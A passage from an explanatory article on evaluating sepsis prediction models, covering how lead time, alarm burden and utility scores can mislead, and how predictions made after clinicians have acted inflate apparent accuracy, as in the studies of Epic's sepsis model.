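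Tuttle and colleagues also object to combining the two groups at all. Sensitivity is measured over eight hours and specificity over a whole encounter. Each makes sense separately, but the AUROC built from them does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes. False alarms that occur before the eight-hour window in patients who later develop sepsis are also not counted.

Differences of this size make it hard to compare models across papers. For predictions more than four hours ahead, the meta-analysis *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* gives a 95% prediction interval for the AUROC of 0.685 to 0.986, which estimates where the result of a similar new study would fall.

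## How are lead time and alarm burden measured, and why do long lead times mislead?

A model said to "predict sepsis six hours ahead" may have a six-hour prediction horizon or a measured lead time of six hours. Only the lead time describes how much warning staff would get, and it depends on several choices unrelated to how well the model predicts.

The woman on the surgical ward had a lead time of 80 minutes, from the alarm at 01:00 to the onset of sepsis at 02:20. Her lead time could be longer without any change in the model's scores. If the ward lowered its alarm threshold from 10% to 5%, her score of 7% on Monday evening would set off an alarm at about 21:00, and the lead time would be more than five hours. If the testers also dated her sepsis by the rise in her SOFA score at 07:00, it would be ten hours.

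Testers also have to decide which alarm to count from and whether to include patients who had none. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) reports a "median timeliness", the median time from the model's first positive prediction to when sepsis presents, among only the cases the model caught. This is a common way to report lead time, but both choices make the model look better. Counting from the first alarm gives the longest possible lead time. Leaving out missed cases excludes patients who got no warning, so a model that catches only one case in ten, each 12 hours ahead, still has a median lead time of 12 hours.

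### Lead time from random alarms

Even a program that ignores the patient can have a long lead time. Suppose it scores a patient every hour and raises an alarm at random 2% of the time, and that sepsis begins just after the 72nd score. The chance of at least one alarm before onset is

1 − 0.98⁷² = 0.77

The program therefore "catches" 77% of such cases. Half of the caught patients have their first alarm by hour 24, so the median lead time is about 48 hours. But only 11% of all cases have an alarm in the six hours before onset, since 1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.11.

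The table repeats the calculation for other alarm rates.

| Chance of an alarm each hour | Cases with any alarm before onset | Median lead time from the first alarm | Median lead time from the latest alarm | Cases with an alarm in the last six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 42 hours | 29 hours | 6% |
| 2% | 77% | 48 hours | 23 hours | 11% |
| 5% | 98% | 58 hours | 13 hours | 26% |

Raising more random alarms increases both the share of cases caught and the lead time measured from the first alarm, but it shortens the lead time measured from the latest alarm. Counting each missed case as a lead time of zero lowers the 2% program's median from 48 hours to 37.

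The program's alarms do not distinguish patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. It flags 77% of controls, who stay 72 hours without developing sepsis, the same share as among the cases. This comparison is valid only if cases and controls have equally long stays because, as with peak scores, a longer stay gives more chances for an alarm.

Real models do better than chance, but some of their early alarms are false alarms in patients who happen to develop sepsis days later. To find out how many, a tester can compare how often the model flags patients who will develop sepsis, 48 hours before onset, with how often it flags controls at the same point in their stays. If the rates are equal, those alarms should not count as early warnings.

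Positive predictive value does not account for the timing of alerts. *Early Warning Systems* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, argues that neglect of timing is one reason such systems have disappointed in practice. It measures alerts against a "time zero", the earliest moment anyone could recognise the condition from the available data and current medical knowledge. If half of a system's alerts are correct, its positive predictive value is 50% whether the correct ones arrive three hours before time zero or three hours after it.

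### One model, three lead times

Dutta and colleagues measured lead time for version 2 of the Epic model from when the score reached the alarm threshold to time zero. They did so under each of the three sepsis definitions introduced earlier, which set time zero by different rules.

| Definition | What sets time zero | Median time from arrival to time zero | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
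|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | The culture or antibiotic | 4.1 hours | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | At least two signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 5.8 hours | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | The earliest of the culture, antibiotic and organ dysfunction | 1.7 hours | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The longest lead time is more than three times the shortest. The definitions rank in the same order by lead time as by time from arrival to time zero, and each median lead time is about 80% of the median time from arrival. The two columns do not cover quite the same patients, since lead time exists only for caught cases. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the difference in lead time comes from how late each definition places time zero, because a model cannot warn about a patient before they arrive.

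This also makes lead times hard to compare between hospitals. Under Sepsis-3, the median time from arrival to time zero was 2.9 hours for patients admitted through the emergency department and 35 hours for direct admissions. A hospital with more direct admissions could report a longer lead time with the same model.

Lead times varied widely around the medians. Under Sepsis-3, a quarter were shorter than 0.9 hours, which leaves little time to examine a patient and order tests. Another quarter were longer than 22.4 hours, and some of those alarms may have been unrelated to the later sepsis. A hospital would learn more from the share of all sepsis cases with an alarm in a useful period, such as one to 12 hours before onset, together with the alarm rate in other patients. Lead times measured to the first treatment can also mislead, because clinicians may already have suspected sepsis when the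 alarm came.

### Why longer windows can have higher AUROCs

The meta-analysis *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* found a higher pooled AUROC for predictions more than four hours ahead than for shorter windows (0.926 against 0.894). This difference does not establish that sepsis is easier to predict further ahead, because the uncertainty is wide, the two figures come from different studies, and no model appears in both groups. The reviewers also chose the four-hour cut-off after registering their protocol and call the comparison exploratory.

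The groups also differ in their patients. Six of the eight short-window studies took place only in intensive care, compared with ten of the 22 long-window studies. Dutta and colleagues found that their model ranked patients less well in intensive care than on wards or in the emergency department, so this difference alone could lower the short-window figure. One long-window study covered 2.76 million patients at 49 community hospitals and had an AUROC of 0.97, while one short-window study was a randomised trial of 304 intensive-care patients and had an AUROC of 0.80.

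The reviewers' "prediction window" seems to mix horizons with lead times. They define it as the reported lead time before onset or clinical confirmation, and they list windows of 3.6, 3.7 and 28 hours alongside round figures such as 6, 12 and 24. Few testers would choose a horizon of 3.7 hours, so the unusual values are probably measured lead times. As the random alarms show, a measured lead time can be long because a model raises many alarms.

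A fairer comparison keeps the patients and the type of model the same and changes only the gap between the data and the event. *Actionwave*, the benchmark for bedside signals, did this with fixed groups of training and test patients. The AUROC for mortality fell from 0.545 with a three-hour gap to 0.537 with a 24-hour gap. For acute kidney injury it peaked at six hours, and for sepsis it dipped at four hours and then recovered. For one surgical task, predicting a coupled change in circulation, it rose from 0.603 at 45 minutes to 0.750 at 75 minutes. Even with fixed patient groups, a longer gap changes which episodes are eligible and how many are positive, because patients must remain under observation for longer. A rise in AUROC as the gap grows is therefore weak evidence that the earlier prediction was easier.

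### Counting events and alarms

Staff respond to alarms to prevent events such as a drop in blood pressure. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues at Bern University Hospital and ETH Zurich made an early, detailed attempt to measure both alarms and events in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care* (2019). Their system scored patients every five minutes for the risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. They defined circulatory failure as raised lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, together with either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation.

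A score every five minutes could mean an alarm every five minutes. The researchers therefore silenced the system for 30 minutes after each alarm, unless the patient went into circulatory failure and recovered in the meantime. They then used two measures:

event recall = events with at least one alarm between eight hours and five minutes beforehand / all events

alarm precision = alarms with an event in the next eight hours / all alarms

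At the threshold Hyland and colleagues chose, the system caught 90% of events, and 29.6% of its alarms were correct. It raised about one alarm per patient every 16 hours. In a 20-bed unit, that would be 30 alarms a day, about 21 of them false. The researchers considered this low compared with other alarm systems in intensive care.

The system had an eight-hour horizon, but its first alarm came on average 2 hours and 32 minutes before the event. It identified 81.8% of events more than two hours ahead. For both figures to hold, many of those first alarms must have come only slightly more than two hours before the event. Describing the system as predicting circulatory failure "eight hours ahead" would match the labels but overstate the typical warning time about threefold.

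Counting events also changes the accuracy figures. The AUPRC was 0.467 when the researchers counted every five-minute score and 0.63 when they counted events and alarms. The second figure is closer to what staff would experience, but it depends on the silencing period. If a score stays above the threshold for the three hours before an event, a 30-minute silencing period turns 36 high scores into about six alarms, while a two-hour period would leave two. All six alarms count as correct, although staff needed only one.

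Silencing also changes the results expected from chance. When Hyland and colleagues compared their system's precision in Bern and Boston, they adjusted for this by running a random classifier with the same silencing rule on both datasets. The same control would show how much of a reported lead time is due to chance.

Event recall gives more weight to patients who have more episodes. The 11,046 patients with circulatory failure had 45,886 episodes, about four each on average, and the model's inputs included the patient's history of instability. A system could therefore reach a high recall by predicting relapses while missing many first episodes. Recall was more than 95% for events in the first eight hours of the stay and about 83% for events after the first day.

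Studies also report alarm rates in several other units. The number needed to evaluate is how many flagged patients or alarms staff must check to find one true case, or 1 divided by the positive predictive value. Dutta and colleagues reported 8.7 under Sepsis-3, at a threshold that caught 82.4% of cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters. Their figure counts encounters, so it can't be compared with the 24 to 69 alarms per case that Wong and colleagues reported for individual scores of the same product. Alarms per patient-hour are easier to convert into workload, as long as it is clear whether they include patients with sepsis and repeated alarms.

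### Rewarding predictions for their timing

Another approach combines accuracy and timing in a single score. Reyna and colleagues designed such a score for the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, a public competition on sepsis prediction. Each hour, an algorithm predicted either sepsis or no sepsis, and each prediction earned or lost points depending on when it was made relative to onset.

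| Hour being scored | Points for predicting sepsis | Points for not predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| 12 to six hours before onset | Rise from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Six hours before to three hours after onset | Fall from 1 to 0 | Fall from 0 to −2 |
| More than three hours after onset | 0 | 0 |
| Any hour for a patient without sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

The organisers added up the points for all patients and rescaled the total:

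normalised utility = (U − U_silent) / (U_best − U_silent)

Here U is the algorithm's total, U_silent is the total for never predicting sepsis and U_best is the highest possible total. A silent algorithm scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and an algorithm that does more harm than good by this measure scores below 0.

*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020) reports that the competition attracted 853 algorithms from 104 teams. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* reports that the top five entries had average scores between 0.4025 and 0.4260 on the two hospital systems that supplied the public data. Never raising an alarm scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, so the best entries scored less than half of the maximum. Another team's score fell from 0.522 on the public data to 0.364 on hidden data that included a third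 hospital system. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism* also reports 0.89 for its own random forest, more than twice the winning score. A gap that large calls for a careful check that no patient's records were in both the training and the test data.

The utility score penalises late and missed predictions, which AUROC does not. But its weights reflect the organisers' judgment, and they penalise false alarms lightly. A correct prediction six hours before onset adds as many points as 20 false alarms subtract. For a sepsis patient whose record covers the whole scoring period, perfect predictions score 17.5 points more than raising no alarms, enough to offset 350 false alarms. An algorithm tuned to this score can therefore raise alarms that are right less than 5% of the time without lowering its score. A hospital with few nurses might prefer very different weights.

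The score also depends on the time of onset, which is uncertain. The 01:00 alarm for the woman on the surgical ward gets about 0.48 points if her sepsis began at 02:20 and a full point if it began at 07:00. Because every hour counts separately, an algorithm must repeat its prediction for hours to collect all the points, even though the tenth alert is of little use to a nurse who has already examined the patient.

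The competition's organisers had found that the usual accuracy measures did not track clinical utility. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) agrees, and adds that the competition needed stronger baselines, meaning simple methods for comparison. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 0.42 reflects an advanced algorithm or could have come from a few rules on temperature and heart rate. Researchers still use the utility score to choose alarm thresholds. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* chose a threshold of 0.3, which gave a utility of 0.494, after also considering the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

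Decision-curve analysis lets the hospital set the weights itself. The user states a threshold probability p, the lowest risk at which checking a patient would be worthwhile, and the net benefit per patient is

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

where n is the number of patients. At p = 5%, finding one sepsis patient is worth 19 unnecessary checks. Of every 1,000 encounters in the study by Dutta and colleagues, the model at its Sepsis-3 threshold correctly flags about 24 and wrongly flags about 187. The net benefit is then equivalent to finding about 14 sepsis patients with no false alarms. At p = 15%, it is about −9, so the hospital would do better to ignore the alarms. The sign changes at 11.4%, the positive predictive value. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms carry little weight.

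### Alert budgets and limited staff

Some recent work starts from the number of alarms that staff can handle. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, set limits on false alerts per hour for warnings of low blood pressure during surgery. For each limit, Zhao picked the alarm threshold that caught the most episodes in one group of patients, then applied it unchanged to another.

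Zhao's counting rules are stricter than those of Hyland and colleagues. Each new alert can be credited with only one episode, which must begin 1 to 15 minutes later. An alert that stays on earns no further credit until it switches off and on again, so a system cannot score well by sounding all the time. A second alert for the same episode counts against precision.

With a limit of 0.25 false alerts per hour and a rule that required two high scores in a row, the model caught 96 of 589 episodes (16.3%) with a precision of 14.0%. The median lead time was six minutes for the episodes it caught, but it would be zero if missed episodes counted as zero. Zhao concluded that the results do not support a claim of reliable early warning, even though the model forecast the depth and duration of low pressure clearly better than a simple projection of the current pressure.

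The budget covers only part of the workload. The model raised 0.45 alerts per hour in the test, but only 0.23 per hour counted as false. Most of the rest either repeated an earlier alert or came during an episode that had already begun. Staff would still hear them, so even when the false-alert rate is low, the total alarm rate can be about twice as high.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to simulate a sepsis programme in which staff cannot check everyone the model flags. One physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift. Each patient has a 10% chance of coming up for a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one. If more patients come up than the assistant has time to check, the simulation chooses among them at random. The percentages are a clinician's estimate, not measurements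 of actual behaviour.

If the assistant can check 60 patients, flagging 80 of the 200 fills the shift exactly, because 60% of the 80 flagged patients and 10% of the other 120 are brought up, which makes 60 in total. Flagging fewer would leave the assistant with unused time. If the assistant can check only 20, flagging 80 still brings up 60 patients, so each flagged patient has only a 20% chance of being checked. For the Epic model, the best policy is then to flag only the 16 patients with the highest scores, which raises their chance to about 43%. With thresholds that ignored capacity, the assistant missed up to 40% of the sepsis patients they could otherwise have reached.

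Capacity also affected which model was better. The Epic model had a higher AUROC than an XGBoost model (0.826 versus 0.806), but when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, up to 22.8% more sepsis patients were checked with the XGBoost model. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half the hospital, but a busy assistant sees only the highest scores, and XGBoost ranked those better. Chan and colleagues propose an "Operational AUC" that counts only the thresholds a hospital would use given its staffing. To calculate it, the hospital has to know how often staff act on alerts.

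### Harm prevented

All of these measures count correct alarms or the patients reached through them. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, argue that none of this equals harm prevented. For a model that scores each patient once, suppose treatment after an alarm multiplies every patient's risk by the same factor ρ. Then

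outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

If treatment always works, ρ is 0 and the alarms prevent every outcome they correctly predicted. The number of true positives is therefore an upper limit on the number of outcomes prevented. If treatment works for only some patients, the actual number may be far lower. Two models can have the same sensitivity but differ in whether treatment can still help the patients they find.

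Repeated scoring makes the problem worse because a real alarm that leads to treatment changes the patient's later measurements, and so the later scores. Stored records, or a silent run, show only what happened without the alarms. Schuler and colleagues conclude that, without strong assumptions, a test that counts every hourly score, like continuous evaluation, estimates neither the alarms a live system would raise nor the harm it could prevent. They recommend counting only each patient's first alarm and treating any later event as potentially preventable. Up to that alarm, the record is the same as it would have been with the system running.

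They illustrated this with simulated patients, each a point that drifts along a line and has an outcome when it crosses a boundary. The intervention pushes a point back but fails if the point is already moving too fast. They compared the counts from records without intervention to the results of a simulated randomised trial.

| Alarm threshold | True positives, every score counted | True positives, first alarm only | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
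|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 289 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 324 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13 | 27 |

In the trial, a threshold of 0.2 prevented eight times as many outcomes as 0.4, although counting every score makes 0.4 look slightly better. At 0.4, 80% of first alarms were correct, compared with 77% at 0.2, but the alarms at 0.4 probably came too late for the push to work. The first-alarm count ranks these two thresholds correctly. It is also higher than the number of outcomes prevented in every row but the last, where the numbers are so small that chance could have reversed the order.

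Schuler and colleagues also applied the methods to the Advanced Alert Monitor, which estimates every hour the chance that a hospital patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. At a 4% threshold, 406,987 hourly scores were high enough for an alarm, and 7% of them were correct. Counting only first alarms left 61,753, and 14% of those came before a deterioration at some point in the stay. The 14% figure is higher partly because it has no time limit.

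Without that time limit, random alarms become a problem again. By the first-alarm count, the program with a 2% chance of an alarm each hour could prevent up to 77% of sepsis cases that begin at hour 72. This is correct as an upper limit, since treatment two days early might conceivably help, but it doesn't justify buying the program. Schuler and colleagues accept that the upper limit is of doubtful use for comparing models when treatment has to come at the right time. They prefer a randomised trial that activates the alarms for one group of patients, suppresses them for the other, and counts both outcomes and alarms.

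## What is left when predictions made after clinicians acted are removed?

An alarm can come hours before the recorded onset of sepsis and still be too late to help. On the surgical ward, the woman's doctor suspected an infection at 02:00 and took blood for a culture at 02:20. Testers who date her sepsis by the rise in her SOFA score at 07:00 would credit an alarm at 03:00 with four hours of lead time, even though it came an hour after the doctor suspected the infection.

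The doctor's actions may have caused that alarm. Clinicians order cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and each order enters the record. If the model uses orders as inputs, a patient's score can rise because a doctor is worried about her. This is a form of label leakage, since the inputs contain information that exists only because someone already suspects the outcome.

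Checks for data from the future do not detect it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that such an order really is in the record when the model produces its score, unlike a discharge code that a careless test supplies too early. They also show how an order can carry information before the laboratory has reported any result. Let b₁ be the share of patients developing sepsis whom clinicians are worried about, and b₀ the share of other patients. Let q₁ be the chance of an order when clinicians are worried, and q₀ the chance when they are not. If worry is the only link between sepsis and the order, then

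difference in order rates = (q₁ − q₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose clinicians worry about 60% of patients who are developing sepsis and 10% of the others, and order a lactate test for 70% of those they worry about and 10% of the rest. Patients developing sepsis then have a 46% chance of a lactate order and other patients 16%, so the order alone helps the model tell the two groups apart. If the hospital tests everyone's lactate on arrival, both groups are equally likely to have an order, and it no longer helps the model distinguish them.

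Models can predict a great deal from records of care. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Beaulieu-Jones's group of about 42.9 million hospitalizations, in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, they came close to published benchmarks for models that used the full record.

### Version 1 of the Epic model

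Much of the evidence about sepsis alarms that follow clinicians' actions concerns version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018. More than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues. The model is a logistic regression with about 50 inputs, including medication orders, according to Epic's director of nursing in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News).

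Clinicians' actions also affected the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Cases that nobody recognised or billed for count as negatives.

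Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis that did not rely on billing codes alone. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the model might have helped treat sooner.

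The alarms came late at other hospitals. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) studied 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals. Version 1 of the model ranked patients better than the hospitals' existing warning score, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.62. But its score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. Some of this delay arose because the hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments, so the first score came a median of seven hours after admission.

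A study described by EHRIntelligence also found that alarms came late. At the higher, more accurate thresholds, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score was high enough to trigger an alarm.

### Three cut-offs at Michigan

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measures how the accuracy of version 1 changes when scores from after clinicians acted are removed. It covers 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The hospital calculated the scores every 20 minutes during normal care. Patients were counted as having sepsis if they met either the Adult Sepsis Event definition or criteria based on SEP-1.

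The researchers treated four kinds of order as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture and a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The earliest order was a lactate test in 47.1% of cases, an antibiotic in 23.7% and a blood culture in 20.0%. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but a quarter came more than 11 hours before.

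Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. They calculated sensitivity and positive predictive value at the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
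| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, the positive predictive value was about the same as the proportion of all patients who had sepsis (4.9%), so an alarm hardly changed a patient's estimated risk. Kamran and colleagues concluded that the model does not help identify cases before clinicians do. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* compared the model's accuracy to a coin toss.

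The sensitivity figures, which don't depend on controls, support part of this conclusion. The model flagged 38% of sepsis patients before they met the criteria, but only 20% before a clinician ordered anything. Almost half of the apparently early alarms therefore came after a clinician had acted.

The AUROC depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. It was 0.62 with no cut-off, 0.61 for scores before fluids were ordered, and 0.53 for scores before the blood culture was ordered. The fluids cut-off made little difference because only about 29% of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC was 0.49 when the researchers combined the two diagnostic orders (lactate test and blood culture) and 0.55 when they combined the two treatment orders (antibiotics and fluids).

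### Does 0.47 mean no better than chance?

The AUROC of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.48, which is clearly below the 0.5 expected of a useless model. This suggests that something in the comparison raised the controls' scores relative to the cases'. The likely cause is that the researchers took the highest scores from unequal stretches of time.

Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and the first order often came even earlier. Controls stayed for a median of 86 hours. The published sensitivities and positive predictive values imply that about a fifth of controls exceeded the score threshold at every cut-off time, as we would expect if their scores were always counted until discharge. Controls therefore had far more chances to get a high score than sepsis patients did.

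The earlier calculation for random scores gives a useless model an AUROC of 5 / (5 + 86), or 0.05, for a case and a control with these median times. A real patient's scores are not independent of each other, so the true effect is much smaller, but it could still be large. Suppose half of the variation in scores comes from fixed differences between patients, and the other half changes at random once a day. A case with a window of five hours or less has one daily value, and a control who stays 86 hours has four. If scores follow a normal distribution, a model with an AUROC of 0.67 on single scores would get about 0.47 on peak scores. The Michigan data may differ a lot from this example, but the model could have had an early signal despite its AUROC of 0.47.

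The highest AUROC, 0.87, used all scores up to discharge. This gave sepsis patients more chances of a high score, because they stayed a median of 268 hours, three times as long as controls. Random scores would produce an AUROC of 0.76 for a case and a control with these median stays. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 therefore reflects much shorter scoring windows for cases as well as the removal of scores from after onset.

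Kamran and colleagues did not shorten the controls' windows to match, but they compared the Epic model with a simpler logistic regression of their own. Their model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no clinicians' orders.

| Scores included | Epic version 1 | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |
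| Loss of AUROC | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The model without orders never used them as inputs, so its loss of 0.09 must come from something other than their disappearance, such as shorter windows and patients who were not yet as ill. If these causes affected both models equally, they account for about three-fifths of the Epic model's loss. The remaining 0.06 would then come from the Epic model's use of clinicians' actions and from other differences between the models. For example, the Epic model also used laboratory results, which are evidence about the patient even when a worried doctor requested the test. The simpler model's inputs could also partly reflect clinicians' suspicion, because nurses may measure vital signs more often when they are concerned.

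The researchers also checked whether the Epic model was less accurate before treatment only because it had too little data. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. When the researchers divided cases into five groups by amount of data, accuracy was lower before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. Lack of data therefore cannot explain the whole loss. But the researchers compared each group with all the controls, so this analysis did not remove the effect of unequal windows.

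### The smaller loss for version 2

Version 2 appears to retain much more of its performance. Wong and colleagues repeated their test of the live model at four health systems, this time using only scores from before the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. If none of these orders came before the Sepsis-3 time, they kept that time as the cut-off.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before the first order | Median lead time to Sepsis-3 | Median lead time to the first order |
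|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, but it does not measure how early the warnings came. In Oregon, the median lead time fell by two-thirds, and at least a quarter of the caught cases had almost no lead time before the first order.

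Epic also changed the labels when it replaced the algorithm. Version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition, as Epic confirmed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. That definition relies on cultures and antibiotics, so clinicians' decisions still help determine the labels. Those decisions also remain among the inputs, which, according to Dutta and colleagues, include procedures and medication administration.

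The new definition may explain part of the smaller loss. If clinicians' orders help set the onset, a test that stops at onset already leaves out many of the scores that follow those orders, so moving the cut-off to the first order removes little more. Kamran and colleagues used criteria that some patients met long after their doctors had acted, so the same step removed more. The difference between the losses at Michigan, 0.15 for version 1 and 0.02 for version 2, therefore does not measure how much the model improved.

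Wong and colleagues made a better comparison by testing both versions on the same patients with the same definition and cut-offs. Version 2 remained moderately accurate on predictions made before clinicians acted, while version 1 did not. This is good evidence that version 2 depends less on clinicians' orders, but the conditions still favoured it because each hospital had tuned it on its own records and only version 2 showed alerts to staff. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a lactate test, the alert necessarily precedes the order, even if the doctor would have ordered the test a few minutes later anyway. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed the timing of orders, but argue that the effect was probably small because version 1 had triggered the same alerts before and the rate of sepsis did not change.

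Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. Under Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, which is unsurprising because the culture or antibiotic already sets the onset. Using only scores from before the first lactate order is a more informative check because that order does not set the onset. In that check, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, about as much as version 1 lost at Michigan. In their discussion, they nevertheless report no significant loss under any definition.

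The same cut raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be odd if the model had only become less accurate. One possible explanation is that the analysis covered mainly patients who had a lactate test. These patients are more likely to have sepsis, which raises the AUPRC, and they are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Yang and colleagues warn that cutting off an evaluation when a clinician acts changes the mix of patients and the share of positives, so the resulting drop in performance cannot measure how much the model depends on clinicians' actions.

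### When could someone have recognised the sepsis?

Clinicians may be ready to treat well before Sepsis-3 onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using written descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). An alarm six hours before onset would have come an hour after that average start time.

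The survey included only eight cases, and clinicians reading a case description can pay it more attention than they could give each patient on a full ward. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey could not measure how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. Even so, the result casts doubt on using Sepsis-3 onset as the deadline for an early warning.

Yang and colleagues propose a different reference time, the earliest moment when the available information was enough to recognise that the patient had departed from the expected clinical course. *Early Warning Systems* had suggested a similar "time zero" in 2019, and Yang and colleagues describe how to estimate it. Reviewers see the record only as it stood at a given time, without later treatment, the outcome or the model's scores. They apply criteria set in advance to patients with and without later complications.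 If they find no departure at one time but find one at the next, the change became recognisable between those times.

Reviewers might find nothing unusual in the surgical patient's record at 21:00 but recognise a change at 00:30, after the nurse had entered the midnight measurements. The 01:00 alarm would then come after the change was recognisable but before the culture at 02:20, so the model would have detected the change before the doctor acted. An alarm before 21:00 would count as a prediction. An alarm between 21:00 and 00:30 would be impossible to classify, because nobody knows exactly when the change became recognisable.

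The proposal also splits the usual lead time into two parts:

event − alarm = (clinical recognition − alarm) + (event − clinical recognition)

Suppose the culture at 02:20 marks when the doctor recognized the problem, and the SOFA rise at 07:00 is the event. The 01:00 alarm then has a lead time of six hours, but it came only 80 minutes before the doctor acted. An alarm at 03:00 would have a lead time of four hours, but it would come 40 minutes after the doctor acted. A model could therefore predict every event far in advance without ever raising an alarm before a clinician acted.

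An alarm's measured lead time also depends on which sign of suspicion testers use. The 01:00 alarm leads by 60 minutes if they use the doctor's written note at 02:00, by 80 minutes if they use the culture, and by 130 minutes if they use the first dose of antibiotic. A lactate test may be routine screening rather than a response to suspicion, and a doctor may worry long before writing anything down. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several signs. They have not yet applied the method to patient data. It would take a lot of reviewers' time, though a hospital could limit the review to a sample of patients.

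### When a late alarm still helps

A model that only reflects a clinician's suspicion can still be useful to other staff. The surgical patient waited 50 minutes between her culture and her antibiotic. An alarm at 02:30 would not have helped the doctor recognise the infection, but it might have led a nurse or pharmacist to prepare the drug sooner. To test for this benefit, the hospital should measure the time from alarm to treatment and whether that time falls when staff can see the alarms.

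Results for version 1 are mixed. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that MetroHealth's emergency department gave antibiotics almost an hour faster with the model, and that patients had shorter stays and lived longer. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin's group that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

Models can also help sort patients after clinicians suspect sepsis. The recommended time limit for antibiotics depends on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock, so doctors have to estimate the risk of both. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used two models to make these estimates for 34,087 patients. About 40% fell into the group with possible sepsis. Very few of them developed it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. A model used this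 way can rely on the culture and lactate orders, because doctors consult it after placing those orders.

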